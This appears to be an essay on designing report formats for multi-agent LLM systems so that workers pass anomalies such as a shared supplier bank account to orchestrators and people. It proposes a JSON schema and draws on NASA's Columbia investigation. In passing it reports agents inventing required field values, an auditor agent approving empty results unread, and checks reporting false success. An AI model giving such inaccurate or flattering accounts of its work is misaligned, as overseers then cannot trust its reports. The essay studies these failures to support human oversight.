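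The fixed keys seem to explain JSON's stability. Key-value lines lost about as many facts as JSON at the start, but then lost them three times as fast. In that format the writer made up a key for each fact, while JSON gave each fact a permanent place, so the next agent had less to decide. But JSON was the only fixed-key format tested, so the models' familiarity with it from training could also be the reason.

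A stable format preserves errors too. In another test, a program replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third message. The wrong name survived to the end in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format, and the right name survived about as often in unaltered chains. The error did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts in any format. Nothing in the messages could have revealed the right name, so the test doesn't show whether a form helps an agent spot a contradiction. It does suggest that a mood label invented to fill a required field would be passed along as reliably as a true one.

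All twelve facts in the briefs had a matching key in the JSON form. No brief included an unforeseen item, such as a note that the on-call contact had left the company, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would file such an item under "people", put it under another key or drop it. The results therefore support fixed fields only for expected information. An anomaly would probably be most at risk in the first message, where the small model lost many facts that did have a key. Each agent was also told to pass on everything, whereas agents in working systems usually select and condense.

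### Message formats and final answers

A format that preserves facts may still not help a team reach better answers. In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) compared three message formats on questions that require several Wikipedia articles and on programming problems. The agents, all running Qwen3.5-9B, sent free prose, prose under fixed labels such as "evidence" and "confidence", or JSON with more tightly constrained fields. Bai and Shi then used two programs, MAS-GEPA and MAS-MIPRO, to rewrite the agents' instructions to raise the score. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across four team arrangements and both kinds of task.

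| Message format | Original instructions | After MAS-GEPA | After MAS-MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Prose under labels | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| JSON | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

Bai and Shi emphasize that the more structured formats gained more from better instructions. But JSON also started lowest, so some of its gain was catching up, and after MAS-GEPA it still scored slightly below free prose. JSON led after MAS-MIPRO largely because its score on one of the eight combinations of team and task jumped from 28 to 48 percent. Without that jump, its average would be 21.6, about the same as free prose.

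In one of the four arrangements, the agents worked alone and voted on the answer, but their original scores on the Wikipedia questions still differed, at 28 percent with free prose and 22 percent with JSON. Since these agents sent each other no messages, the gap must come from chance or from the format's effect on each agent's own work, as in Fan's math experiments. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence on whether prose or JSON is better for communication, and it does not measure whether agents pass on findings that nobody requested.

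### A formal measure of the loss

Information theory offers a way to define what a handoff loses without choosing a format first. Let *Y* be whatever the receiving agent needs to get right, *E* the sender's evidence and *M* the message that the sender writes from it. The loss is

$$I(Y;E\mid M) = H(Y\mid M) - H(Y\mid E)$$

Here *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about *Y*, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty and a certain outcome has none. The loss is the receiver's uncertainty after reading the message minus its uncertainty if it had all the evidence. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, credit this result to Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. It applies when forecasts are scored by log loss, which penalizes a forecast more the less probability it gave to what happened.

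In the invoice example, let *Y* be whether a batch contains fraud. Suppose one batch in ten has a bank account shared by unconnected suppliers, and half of those batches, but no others, contain fraud. The worker reports 200, 0 and "pass" for every batch, so the orchestrator can only estimate a 5 percent chance of fraud for each one.

- With the message, the uncertainty is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.286 bits.
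- With the invoices, the answer is certain for nine batches in ten and a coin toss for the tenth, so the average uncertainty is 0.1 bits.
- The handoff loses the difference, about 0.186 bits per batch.

A yes-or-no field for shared accounts would reduce the loss to zero. But if *Y* were which suppliers to stop paying, that field would not be enough, because it doesn't name them. Someone has to choose *Y* before calculating the loss, and an anomaly often matters to a question nobody has thought to ask.

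The measure is also an average, so it gives little weight to rare events. If only one batch in a thousand had a shared account, the measured loss would fall to about 0.005 bits, even though the company would lose just as much money each time. A designer who cut the fields whose removal caused the smallest average loss would remove those for rare anomalies first.

Rereading a short report can't recover what the sender left out. Ao and colleagues distinguish reviewing the same reports, which can help an agent use them better, from returning to the source, which adds information. In one of their examples, a service center can cover eleven of twelve appointments and needs one outside provider for the twelfth. A specialist could report whether a particular provider is available, which sometimes completes the plan. Or it could report whether any provider is available, in which case after a "yes"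 the coordinator knows which record to open. The two reports are equally short and accurate but leave the coordinator with different amounts of work. Either way, the coordinator knows that its plan is incomplete, whereas an orchestrator that has received "pass" has no such reason to go back to the source.

### When a probability is enough

Many report forms ask for a confidence score instead of the facts behind it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) identifies when the score alone is sufficient. If the agents' private observations are independent given the true answer and the shared information, a reader can combine their probabilities without loss.

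Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70 percent of the time, and all three see the same inspection, which is right 75 percent of the time. If every reading indicates a fault, the inspection gives odds of 3 to 1 and each sensor multiplies them by 7/3, so each agent reports 7 to 1, or 87.5 percent. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra counts and gives about 38 to 1, or 97.4 percent. Averaging the three reports would give only 87.5 percent.

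Probabilities fail when the answer depends on how separate pieces of evidence fit together. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each type is equally likely, so both agents always correctly report a 50 percent chance of a match. These reports give no information about whether the connectors match, but exchanging the connector types would settle the question. In a harder version with capacity and temperature requirements, combined probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the specifications got all 60 right. The two Qwen models had reported exact probabilities, so the errors came from the format.

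The shared bank account has the same structure. If the orchestrator gave the three suppliers to three different workers, each worker would see an ordinary invoice with an ordinary account number. None would have an anomaly to report, even on a form with a large box for anomalies, and each could honestly report a low probability of fraud. Only comparing the account numbers would reveal the problem.

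When the receiver asks first, the sender may not have to pass on everything. Chu and Shen gave one agent a manual and another an error code to look up, and limited messages to 64 tokens. When the agent with the manual sent as many entries as would fit, the team answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the other agent sent the code first, the team answered all 100 correctly. In a smaller test, a compact encoding that fit the whole manual within the limit worked just as well, so the advantage of asking first depended on how the messages were written. Asking first helps with anomalies only when the receiver already suspects what to ask about.

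### Summaries of summaries

An agent may also fail to pass on a fact because it doesn't yet know the fact matters. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. In one, a player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out which lamps show the correct dial settings. Each attempt, or "life", has a different starting position and earns a score from 0 to 5.

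In the main experiment, eight agents play one life each, and each receives only a note of up to 300 characters from the previous agent. The rules fit in that space, since all six models scored at least 4.61 with a 300-character note written by the game's designer. In three other versions, Liu let the writer of each note read the full record of earlier lives, gave players that record instead of a note, or had a single agent play all eight lives. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did in the last four lives, averaged over the ten games in which it lost most through handoffs.

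| What each player receives | What the writer of the note can read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 300-character note | Previous note and latest life | 1.65 |
| 300-character note | Full record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| Full record of earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all eight lives | No note | 4.24 |

The chain of notes lost 2.59 points compared with the single agent, and writing each note from the full record recovered 1.82 of them, or 70 percent. GPT-6 Astra recovered 82 percent of its loss this way, but the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40 percent. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.64 points, and the full record recovered 0.39 of them. So most of the stronger models' loss came from summarizing summaries, and some remained because a writer with the full record still had to compress it.

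Liu attributes the result to how the agents learn. A rule that takes several lives to work out starts as scattered observations, such as a lamp that blinked unexpectedly. An agent that can't interpret the blink tends to leave it out, so its successor can't compare it with a second one. These observations are anomalies in the sense used here, and each became meaningful only when compared with others that a different agent had seen. Smelser's review slides for STS-113 had a similar weakness because they summarized earlier decisions about foam instead of the evidence behind them.

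The notes preserved conclusions well but rarely added missing ones. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was correct in one note stayed correct in the next 89 percent of the time. The next note repeated a wrong fact 60 percent of the time and added a missing one only 14 percent of the time.

Asking for structured notes did not reduce the loss. When Liu limited notes to 300 characters and asked GPT-6.1 Sol for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, it scored 1.57, against 1.65 with an ordinary note. With 1,500 characters, asking it to mark what it had verified and record what it couldn't explain produced a score of 3.49, against 3.83 with an ordinary note. Asking for anomalies therefore didn't help, at least when the writer had seen only one life. Raising the limit did help ordinary notes, possibly because they could then include raw observations along with conclusions.

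The games are small and artificial, so the size of the loss may not carry over to ordinary work. But the comparison between writers is unusually well controlled, because only the writer's access to the record changed while the limit, the request and the reader stayed the same.

### Keeping the original within reach

A single agent that kept everything would avoid these losses, but long histories make language models less reliable. On a ledger reconciliation task, Anchan and Sen measured how one model's accuracy fell as its history grew and how much it lost when it passed a summary to a fresh agent. They predicted that splitting the task into five-step portions would work better than using a single agent beyond about ten steps. It did at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they ran no other lengths, so the crossover point is untested.

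Liu advises keeping the raw record outside the agents' working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Anthropic describes a related practice in its research system, where workers can save their output in outside storage, such as files, and return only a short reference to it. Anthropic says the aims are to reduce the "game of telephone" and to avoid copying long outputs through the conversation, and recommends it especially for code, reports and charts. The orchestrator also saves its plan to memory, because the system cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens. At the end, a separate agent goes through the documents and the finished report to find the source for each claim.

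Anthropic doesn't report how much information the files preserve, so its account shows that the method is practical but not how well it works. A file also helps only if the worker writes the anomaly down and somebody reads it. If the invoice worker sent only "pass" and a link to its notes, the orchestrator would have little reason to follow the link.

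## Designing reports that keep anomalies prominent

A company could redesign the invoice form in an afternoon, but it would take longer to make sure that workers use the new fields and that someone acts on what they write.

### The invoice form, one change at a time

The new form opens with a headline, a full sentence stating the worker's most serious finding. This field alone would let the worker write, "Three suppliers with no known connection list the same bank account." A full sentence can still mislead, as the Boeing slide's title did, so the instructions should ask for the finding most likely to change the reader's decision.

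The worker should write the headline last, so that it doesn't commit to a conclusion before setting out its findings. The schema therefore puts the headline at the end, and software moves it to the top so that the orchestrator reads it first.

The result field gains an escape value, "insufficient_evidence", so a worker with illegible scans doesn't have to report "pass" or "fail". But that value doesn't show what went wrong, and the headline has room for only one finding when a worker might have two, such as the shared account and an invoice dated next year.

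A catch-all field called "unexpected" solves both problems. It is a required list, which the worker can leave empty but can't omit. Its JSON Schema description asks for anything unexpected "whether or not it concerns arithmetic", which widens the worker's narrow instructions. The list comes before the result so that the worker considers any oddities before giving a verdict.

Each entry in the list must quote the invoices, so software can search them for the quotation and reject the report if it is missing. This catches invented evidence but not poor reasoning, since a report could quote real account numbers for suppliers that turn out to belong to one group. A quotation also can't show that there were no errors. To verify the number of invoices checked, the designer could require the total printed on each one, which would expose a worker that opened only 140. That would add a couple of thousand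 tokens, so the schema here keeps the simple count.

Quotations also protect a finding from later paraphrase. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a personal-assistant system that failed two days in a row with the error "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The original error message included the cause, that a backup provider's free quota had run out, but three programs in turn each passed on less of the message.

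To stop a payment, a worker fills in the "stop" field, which has a place for each part of a blocker. If there is nothing to stop, the worker enters null. Without that option, a worker with no concerns would still have to name an owner and a condition, and might invent them. The list of owners includes "unknown" so that a worker that doesn't know the owner doesn't have to guess.

The report also needs a link to the full record, which consists of the invoices and the worker's log. Software should add the link, because a model could make up a file name. The schema therefore omits the link.

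```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "unexpected": {
      "type": "array",
      "description": "Anything you did not expect in the invoices, whether or not it concerns arithmetic.",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "observation": { "type": "string" },
          "quotations": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } }
        },
        "required": ["observation", "quotations"],
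        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    },
    "invoices_checked": { "type": "integer" },
    "errors_found": { "type": "integer" },
    "result": { "type": "string", "enum": ["pass", "fail", "insufficient_evidence"] },
    "stop": {
      "anyOf": [
        { "type": "null" },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "forbidden_action": { "type": "string" },
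            "lifted_when": { "type": "string" },
            "owner": { "type": "string", "enum": ["head_of_accounts", "purchasing", "unknown"] },
            "allowed_meanwhile": { "type": "string" }
          },
          "required": ["forbidden_action", "lifted_when", "owner", "allowed_meanwhile"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      ]
    },
    "headline": { "type": "string" }
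  },
  "required": ["unexpected", "invoices_checked", "errors_found", "result", "stop", "headline"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

For the batch with the shared account, the worker could now submit this report:

```json
{
  "unexpected": [
    {
      "observation": "Three suppliers with no known connection list the same bank account.",
      "quotations": [
        "Invoice 0031: Pay to account 4471 0926",
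        "Invoice 0118: Pay to account 4471 0926",
        "Invoice 0164: Pay to account 4471 0926"
      ]
    }
  ],
  "invoices_checked": 200,
  "errors_found": 0,
  "result": "pass",
  "stop": {
    "forbidden_action": "Paying invoices 0031, 0118 and 0164",
    "lifted_when": "Someone has confirmed each supplier's account by telephone",
    "owner": "head_of_accounts",
    "allowed_meanwhile": "Paying the other 197 invoices"
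  },
  "headline": "Three suppliers share a bank account, so their payments should wait."
}
```

The result is still "pass", because the arithmetic is correct. Payment software that reads only the result would release all the money, so the company also has to make it check "stop" first.

### Tested changes and plausible ones

Researchers have tested several of these changes, or something close to them, though none of the tests used a form like this one.

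| Change | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Escape value | Usman compared forms with and without escape values | GPT-5.5 stopped inventing answers, but most open-weight models did not |
| Stop condition | Sun and colleagues restored a stop label to damaged handoffs | Forbidden actions fell from 81.2 percent to zero, with an executor told to obey such labels |
| Doubts before the verdict | Aggarwal had models classify a question before answering it | Predictions of unknowable share prices fell from 54 to 10 percent |
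| Request for the unexpected | Guey and colleagues added a sentence asking to hear about messages to other AI agents | Agents reported them in 127 of 128 sessions, up from 16 |
| Access to the full record | Liu let the writer of each note read every earlier attempt | GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 70 percent of its loss in the ten worst games |
| Full-sentence headline | Garner and Alley compared two designs of teaching slides | Students understood more, but the designs differed in other ways too |
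| Verbatim quotation | Usman's ticket form required one | GPT-5.5 never invented a quotation, although it invented a mood every time |

The catch-all field is the hardest to judge. Guey and colleagues added a sentence naming what they wanted reported, but a catch-all has to work for things nobody has named. Drexel and colleagues' "other findings" field had text in about three out of four reports, but there a model was sorting observations that radiologists had already written down. When Liu asked agents to record what they couldn't explain, the agents did no better than with an ordinary note. A catch-all field therefore plausibly preserves an anomaly the worker has already noticed, but it is much less clear that it makes a worker notice more.

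An experimenter could test this by running the 200 invoices through three versions of the form: one with no catch-all field, one with the general field in the schema above, and one that asks specifically about bank details. If only the third version produced reports of the shared account, the general field would be of little use.

Access to the record may also help less than a designer expects. In *One state, many questions*, Ge and Qiu (2026) asked language models 189 questions about microscope slides of breast cancer. Two leading models got 50 to 63 percent right when they read a description of the slide written before anyone knew the question. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 67 percent. Even a description of 6,140 words didn't help enough, and they estimate that describing a whole slide in that much detail would take 1.8 million words.

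Four models that could query software that had processed the whole slide got 78 to 79 percent right. Models that looked at parts of the slide directly scored 58 to 66 percent, and letting them choose their own views did not help. The software had learned from labeled slides, so part of its advantage came from training, not from access to the whole slide. Although the study isn't about handoffs between agents, it suggests that an orchestrator would find a way to search 200 invoices more useful than a link to them. The search could, for example, list every account number that appears under more than one supplier.

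### Channels outside the form

The worker's report reaches the company only through the orchestrator, which may drop or soften parts of it. Organizations that do dangerous work often let people raise problems outside the normal report.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described two cards that shuttle workers could use. United Space Alliance, a NASA contractor, issued a "Time Out" card stating that every employee had the right to call a time out, with or without the card. The Michoud Assembly Facility, which built the external tanks, had a card with a script in which the worker gets the other person's attention, states a level of concern, describes the problem, "real or perceived", suggests a solution if there is one, and asks for a response. The worker says "This is stupid!" if all that fails.

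The Michoud card is itself a report format with a fixed set of steps. Unlike the invoice form, it leaves the subject open, so a worker who has only a suspicion can still use it. One step is to ask the listener for agreement, which requires a reply.

These cards covered safety on the shop floor, where the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found healthy programs. But the Board also wrote that shuttle staff seldom used hazard reporting, that NASA sometimes disregarded safety time-outs, and that dissenting opinions had difficulty rising through the hierarchy despite an anonymous reporting system. It argued that such channels work only if people don't fear retribution and managers pay attention.

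The Board contrasted NASA with Naval Reactors, the organization responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion. Naval Reactors insists on hearing minority opinions, and its leaders hold that if there are none, management must make a thorough and critical examination itself. The program had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident, but it also had strict training, independent technical authority and formal written reports, so it is unclear how much the rule on dissent contributed. Under the same rule, a month of empty "unexpected" lists for the invoices would be a reason for a person to read some batches.

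NASA later added a formal dissent process to NPR 7120.5, its management rules for space flight programs. A team member who disagrees with a decision may support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. If time allows, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their opposing positions, and the next level of management decides. Management gives the dissenter a written decision and keeps it in the project's record, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency. Rodney Rocha did not have this process available when he wrote, but never sent, his angry e-mail about the missing images.

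The equivalent for a worker agent would be a tool it can use at any point in the task, separately from its final report. The tool would send a message to a person, or to a log that the orchestrator can't edit. Like NASA's procedure, it could distinguish an objection that is only for the record from one that should hold up the action until somebody decides. The message would need little more than the parts of the Michoud card.

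Existing systems often let the orchestrator decide when to contact people. In *Agon*, the autonomous research system, a dispatcher agent notifies people at milestones. It asks them for help when an agent fails repeatedly, reaches a limit, finds that a server is unavailable or faces a major scientific decision that the files can't settle. The system is designed to interrupt people rarely, which is sensible when it runs for weeks. But a run that otherwise looks normal doesn't trigger a request for help, however strange its results are.

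The channel must also keep working when the system it reports on fails. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a nine-hour outage of the assistant's message gateway in which three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter silenced notifications, including those meant for emergencies. A monitoring program logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart program reported success without checking that the gateway worked. The system's owner now sends alerts about the gateway by a route that does not depend on it.

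Any agent with a time-out tool would probably also need instructions to use it, with examples that go beyond its assigned task. Guey and colleagues' agents rarely used theirs until they were asked to.

### Rules for whoever receives the report

The receiver can bury an anomaly as easily as the worker can, so it is useful to require a recorded decision on every anomaly in a report. The receiver acts on it, holds the action, passes the anomaly to someone else or dismisses it, and writes down the reason and who decided.

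Software can enforce part of this rule. If each anomaly has a number, the orchestrator's schema can require an entry for every number, and a validator can reject a report with one missing. The validator can't check whether the reasons are good. An orchestrator could write "reviewed, no concern" against every number, much as NASA's reviewers approved the STS-113 flight using new wording but no new evidence. But dismissed anomalies would remain in the record, so someone could count them later. NASA's anomaly database did not allow this for the foam loss on STS-112.

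The decision should also go back to the worker that raised the problem, or to the person responsible for that worker. Kennedy Space Center once had what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called a "closed loop", in which inspectors used corrective action reports and two-way memos to return problems and their remedies to whoever had first noted them. A manager replaced these with a contractor's database that required neither a reply nor a deadline. The person who found a problem is often best placed to see that a remedy doesn't address it, but can't do so without hearing about the remedy.

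An agent may no longer be running when the decision arrives, so the system could add the decision to the next agent's instructions. If a clerk confirmed that the three suppliers used the same finance company, later agents would not have to raise the question again. The risk is that they would treat a familiar anomaly as an understood one, as NASA's managers came to do with foam strikes. The entry should therefore state which suppliers the clerk checked and how, so that a fourth supplier with the same account number counts as a new anomaly.

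The receiver also needs to know whether an empty field means "nothing there" or "couldn't look". In the longest failure that *When Errors Become Narratives* covers, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days. The operating system was blocking both the backup program and the tools that investigators used to diagnose the failure. Those tools returned nothing, and the diagnosis software recorded "normal/empty". The fix was to record a blocked tool as "sandbox_denied", an escape value for a diagnostic program.

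### Reading the output itself

A report can fill in every field and follow every rule even when the work behind it is worthless. *Agon* describes a robot policy that never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes, all logged as normal completions. "Completed" presumably meant only that the attempt had run to its end. A count of contacts with the object would have exposed the failure, but someone would have had to think to include that field beforehand.

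*Agon* mentions the case in one sentence and gives no logs, so the case is only an illustration. Its taxonomy classes such failures as invisible to every agent and as needing continuous human monitoring. It also points out that an agent system catches a failure only if some agent has the job of catching it. The scientist, coder and auditor agents may each assume that another has checked.

*When Errors Become Narratives*, by the independent researcher Wei Wu, describes a working system in more detail. Wu's assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner by messaging app. It had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its own rules. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 failures that reached the live system without setting off an alarm. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and the tests and checks kept passing through most of them.

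In one case, a malformed character in a web page caused errors in a nightly job that looked for themes in the owner's notes. Because of a logging mistake, the error messages went into the file meant for the notes. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), which the system delivered as a routine digest. Every part of the program had worked as designed, and the finished text looked normal.

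A person using the product caught about 70 percent of the silent failures, typically after noticing that a digest looked shallow or that a message had arrived in two parts. Wu labels the figure qualitative, and the study included only failures that the automated indicators had missed. It therefore shows who notices the problems that tests miss, at least in one system with one attentive owner, but not that people detect more problems than tests do overall. Claude helped run the system, classify the incidents and draft the paper, and no independent reader checked the classifications.

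Wu also found that the checks in place before each of 15 incidents could not have fully caught it, though two incidents had partial early warnings. In 12 of the 15, no check had ever covered that type of problem. Checks that Wu added afterwards would have blocked at least half of a repeat in 13 of the 15. Automated checks share this limit with named fields on a form, since both work well for problems that somebody has already met.

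Wu responded by spending 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's output as a user would, with no coding allowed. These readings kept finding more problems than the automated checks did. Wu also set up a model to criticize the previous day's output. It found real faults, including an invented claim, but it also made mistakes, once reporting that a complete text had been cut short. An AI reader may be a useful addition to the weekly reading but is a poor replacement for it.

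Human readers also make mistakes. The system wrote an appendix to *Agon* about its own work, which describes videos in which objects floated and grippers closed on air. The team believed for a day that the experiment had collapsed, then found that the video software had frozen and the robot policies had been running correctly. Section 4.3 of the paper describes similar videos as proof that the agents missed a real failure, which conflicts with the appendix if the videos are the same. Either way, the videos deserved attention, and the safest report would have described what they showed and left the diagnosis open.

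For the invoices, someone would open a dozen randomly chosen batches each week and read them alongside the workers' reports. This reader should preferably not be responsible for paying suppliers on time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made a similar point using the example of the Aerospace Corporation, which checks launches for the US Air Force and isn't responsible for their schedule or cost. The board credited this independent check with reducing engineering errors, and cited failure rates of 2.9 percent for the Air Force's rockets and 14.6 percent for commercial ones, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

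### Costs and objections

False alarms are the most obvious drawback. Suppose a worker reports something unexpected in 5 percent of harmless batches, and one batch in a thousand contains fraud, which the worker always reports. In 1,000 batches, the company would get about 50 false alarms and one real one. If each takes ten minutes to check, a clerk would spend eight and a half hours to find one fraud. That is probably worthwhile for the company, but the clerk may stop reading carefully after the first forty reports. Holding only the suspicious payments reduces the harm from each false alarm, since the company delays three payments instead of 200.

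Severity labels don't help readers tell reports apart if every report has the same one. According to the appendix to *Agon*, an auditor agent rated 104 of its 105 reports critical. The one report with a milder rating approved an experiment whose results files were all empty, because the auditor had counted the folders without opening the files. This is weak evidence, since the system was describing itself, but most entries on NASA's hazard list were also in the top class. A worker could instead rank its findings against one another, which puts them in order even when all are serious.

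Workers may also leave the "unexpected" list empty out of habit. At Kennedy Space Center, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found 20 recorded rejections in 141,127 inspections, a rate it called statistically improbable. Managers had discouraged inspectors from rejecting a contractor's work and told them to help fix problems informally. Problems fixed this way left no record, so the low number reflected how people used the form rather than the quality of the work.

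Requiring at least one entry would not solve this, because models that must reach a minimum tend to pad their lists. A better check is to plant an anomaly occasionally, such as a batch with a known shared account, and see whether the worker reports it and the orchestrator holds the payment. Wu tests automated checks this way, deliberately breaking the system to see whether each one responds. This exposed 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and reporting success every time. Planted invoices would need a safeguard so that no real payment depended on the outcome.

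The redesigned report is about ten times as long as the old one. This hardly matters with one worker, but an orchestrator with a hundred workers would have to read about 20,000 tokens, most of them routine, and irrelevant text makes its answers worse. Software could pass on only the headline, the result and any stop, and keep the rest in a file. It should pass on the stop in full, because when Wang and colleagues limited handoffs to 25 words, the models kept the facts and cut the restrictions.

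Some models ignore an escape value, and a form can't fix that, but a developer can test for it beforehand with questions that have no answer. Software can also withhold a model's answer when confidence is low. The slide-reading software that Ge and Qiu built gives a probability for each possible answer. Its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 79 to 88 percent when it left out the fifth of answers with the lowest confidence, which a person would then have to handle. This works only if the probabilities are reliable. With constrained decoding, a developer who runs the model could also log how much probability the mask removed. In the earlier example, 35 percent of the model's probability was on words other than "pass" and "fail", which would have been a useful warning.

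Forms tend to grow. After the shared account, someone will reasonably want a field for shared accounts, and after the next surprise another field, until the form has forty fields and the important line is near the bottom again. Wu adopted a standing rule that removing complexity takes priority over adding protection, partly because fixes had caused new failures. One repair for a silent fault stopped twenty scripts partway through. A fair way to decide whether to drop a field would be to plant the anomaly it is meant to catch and check whether it does. Dropping any field that hasn't changed a decision in a year would be simpler, but a field for a rare anomaly would nearly always fail that test.
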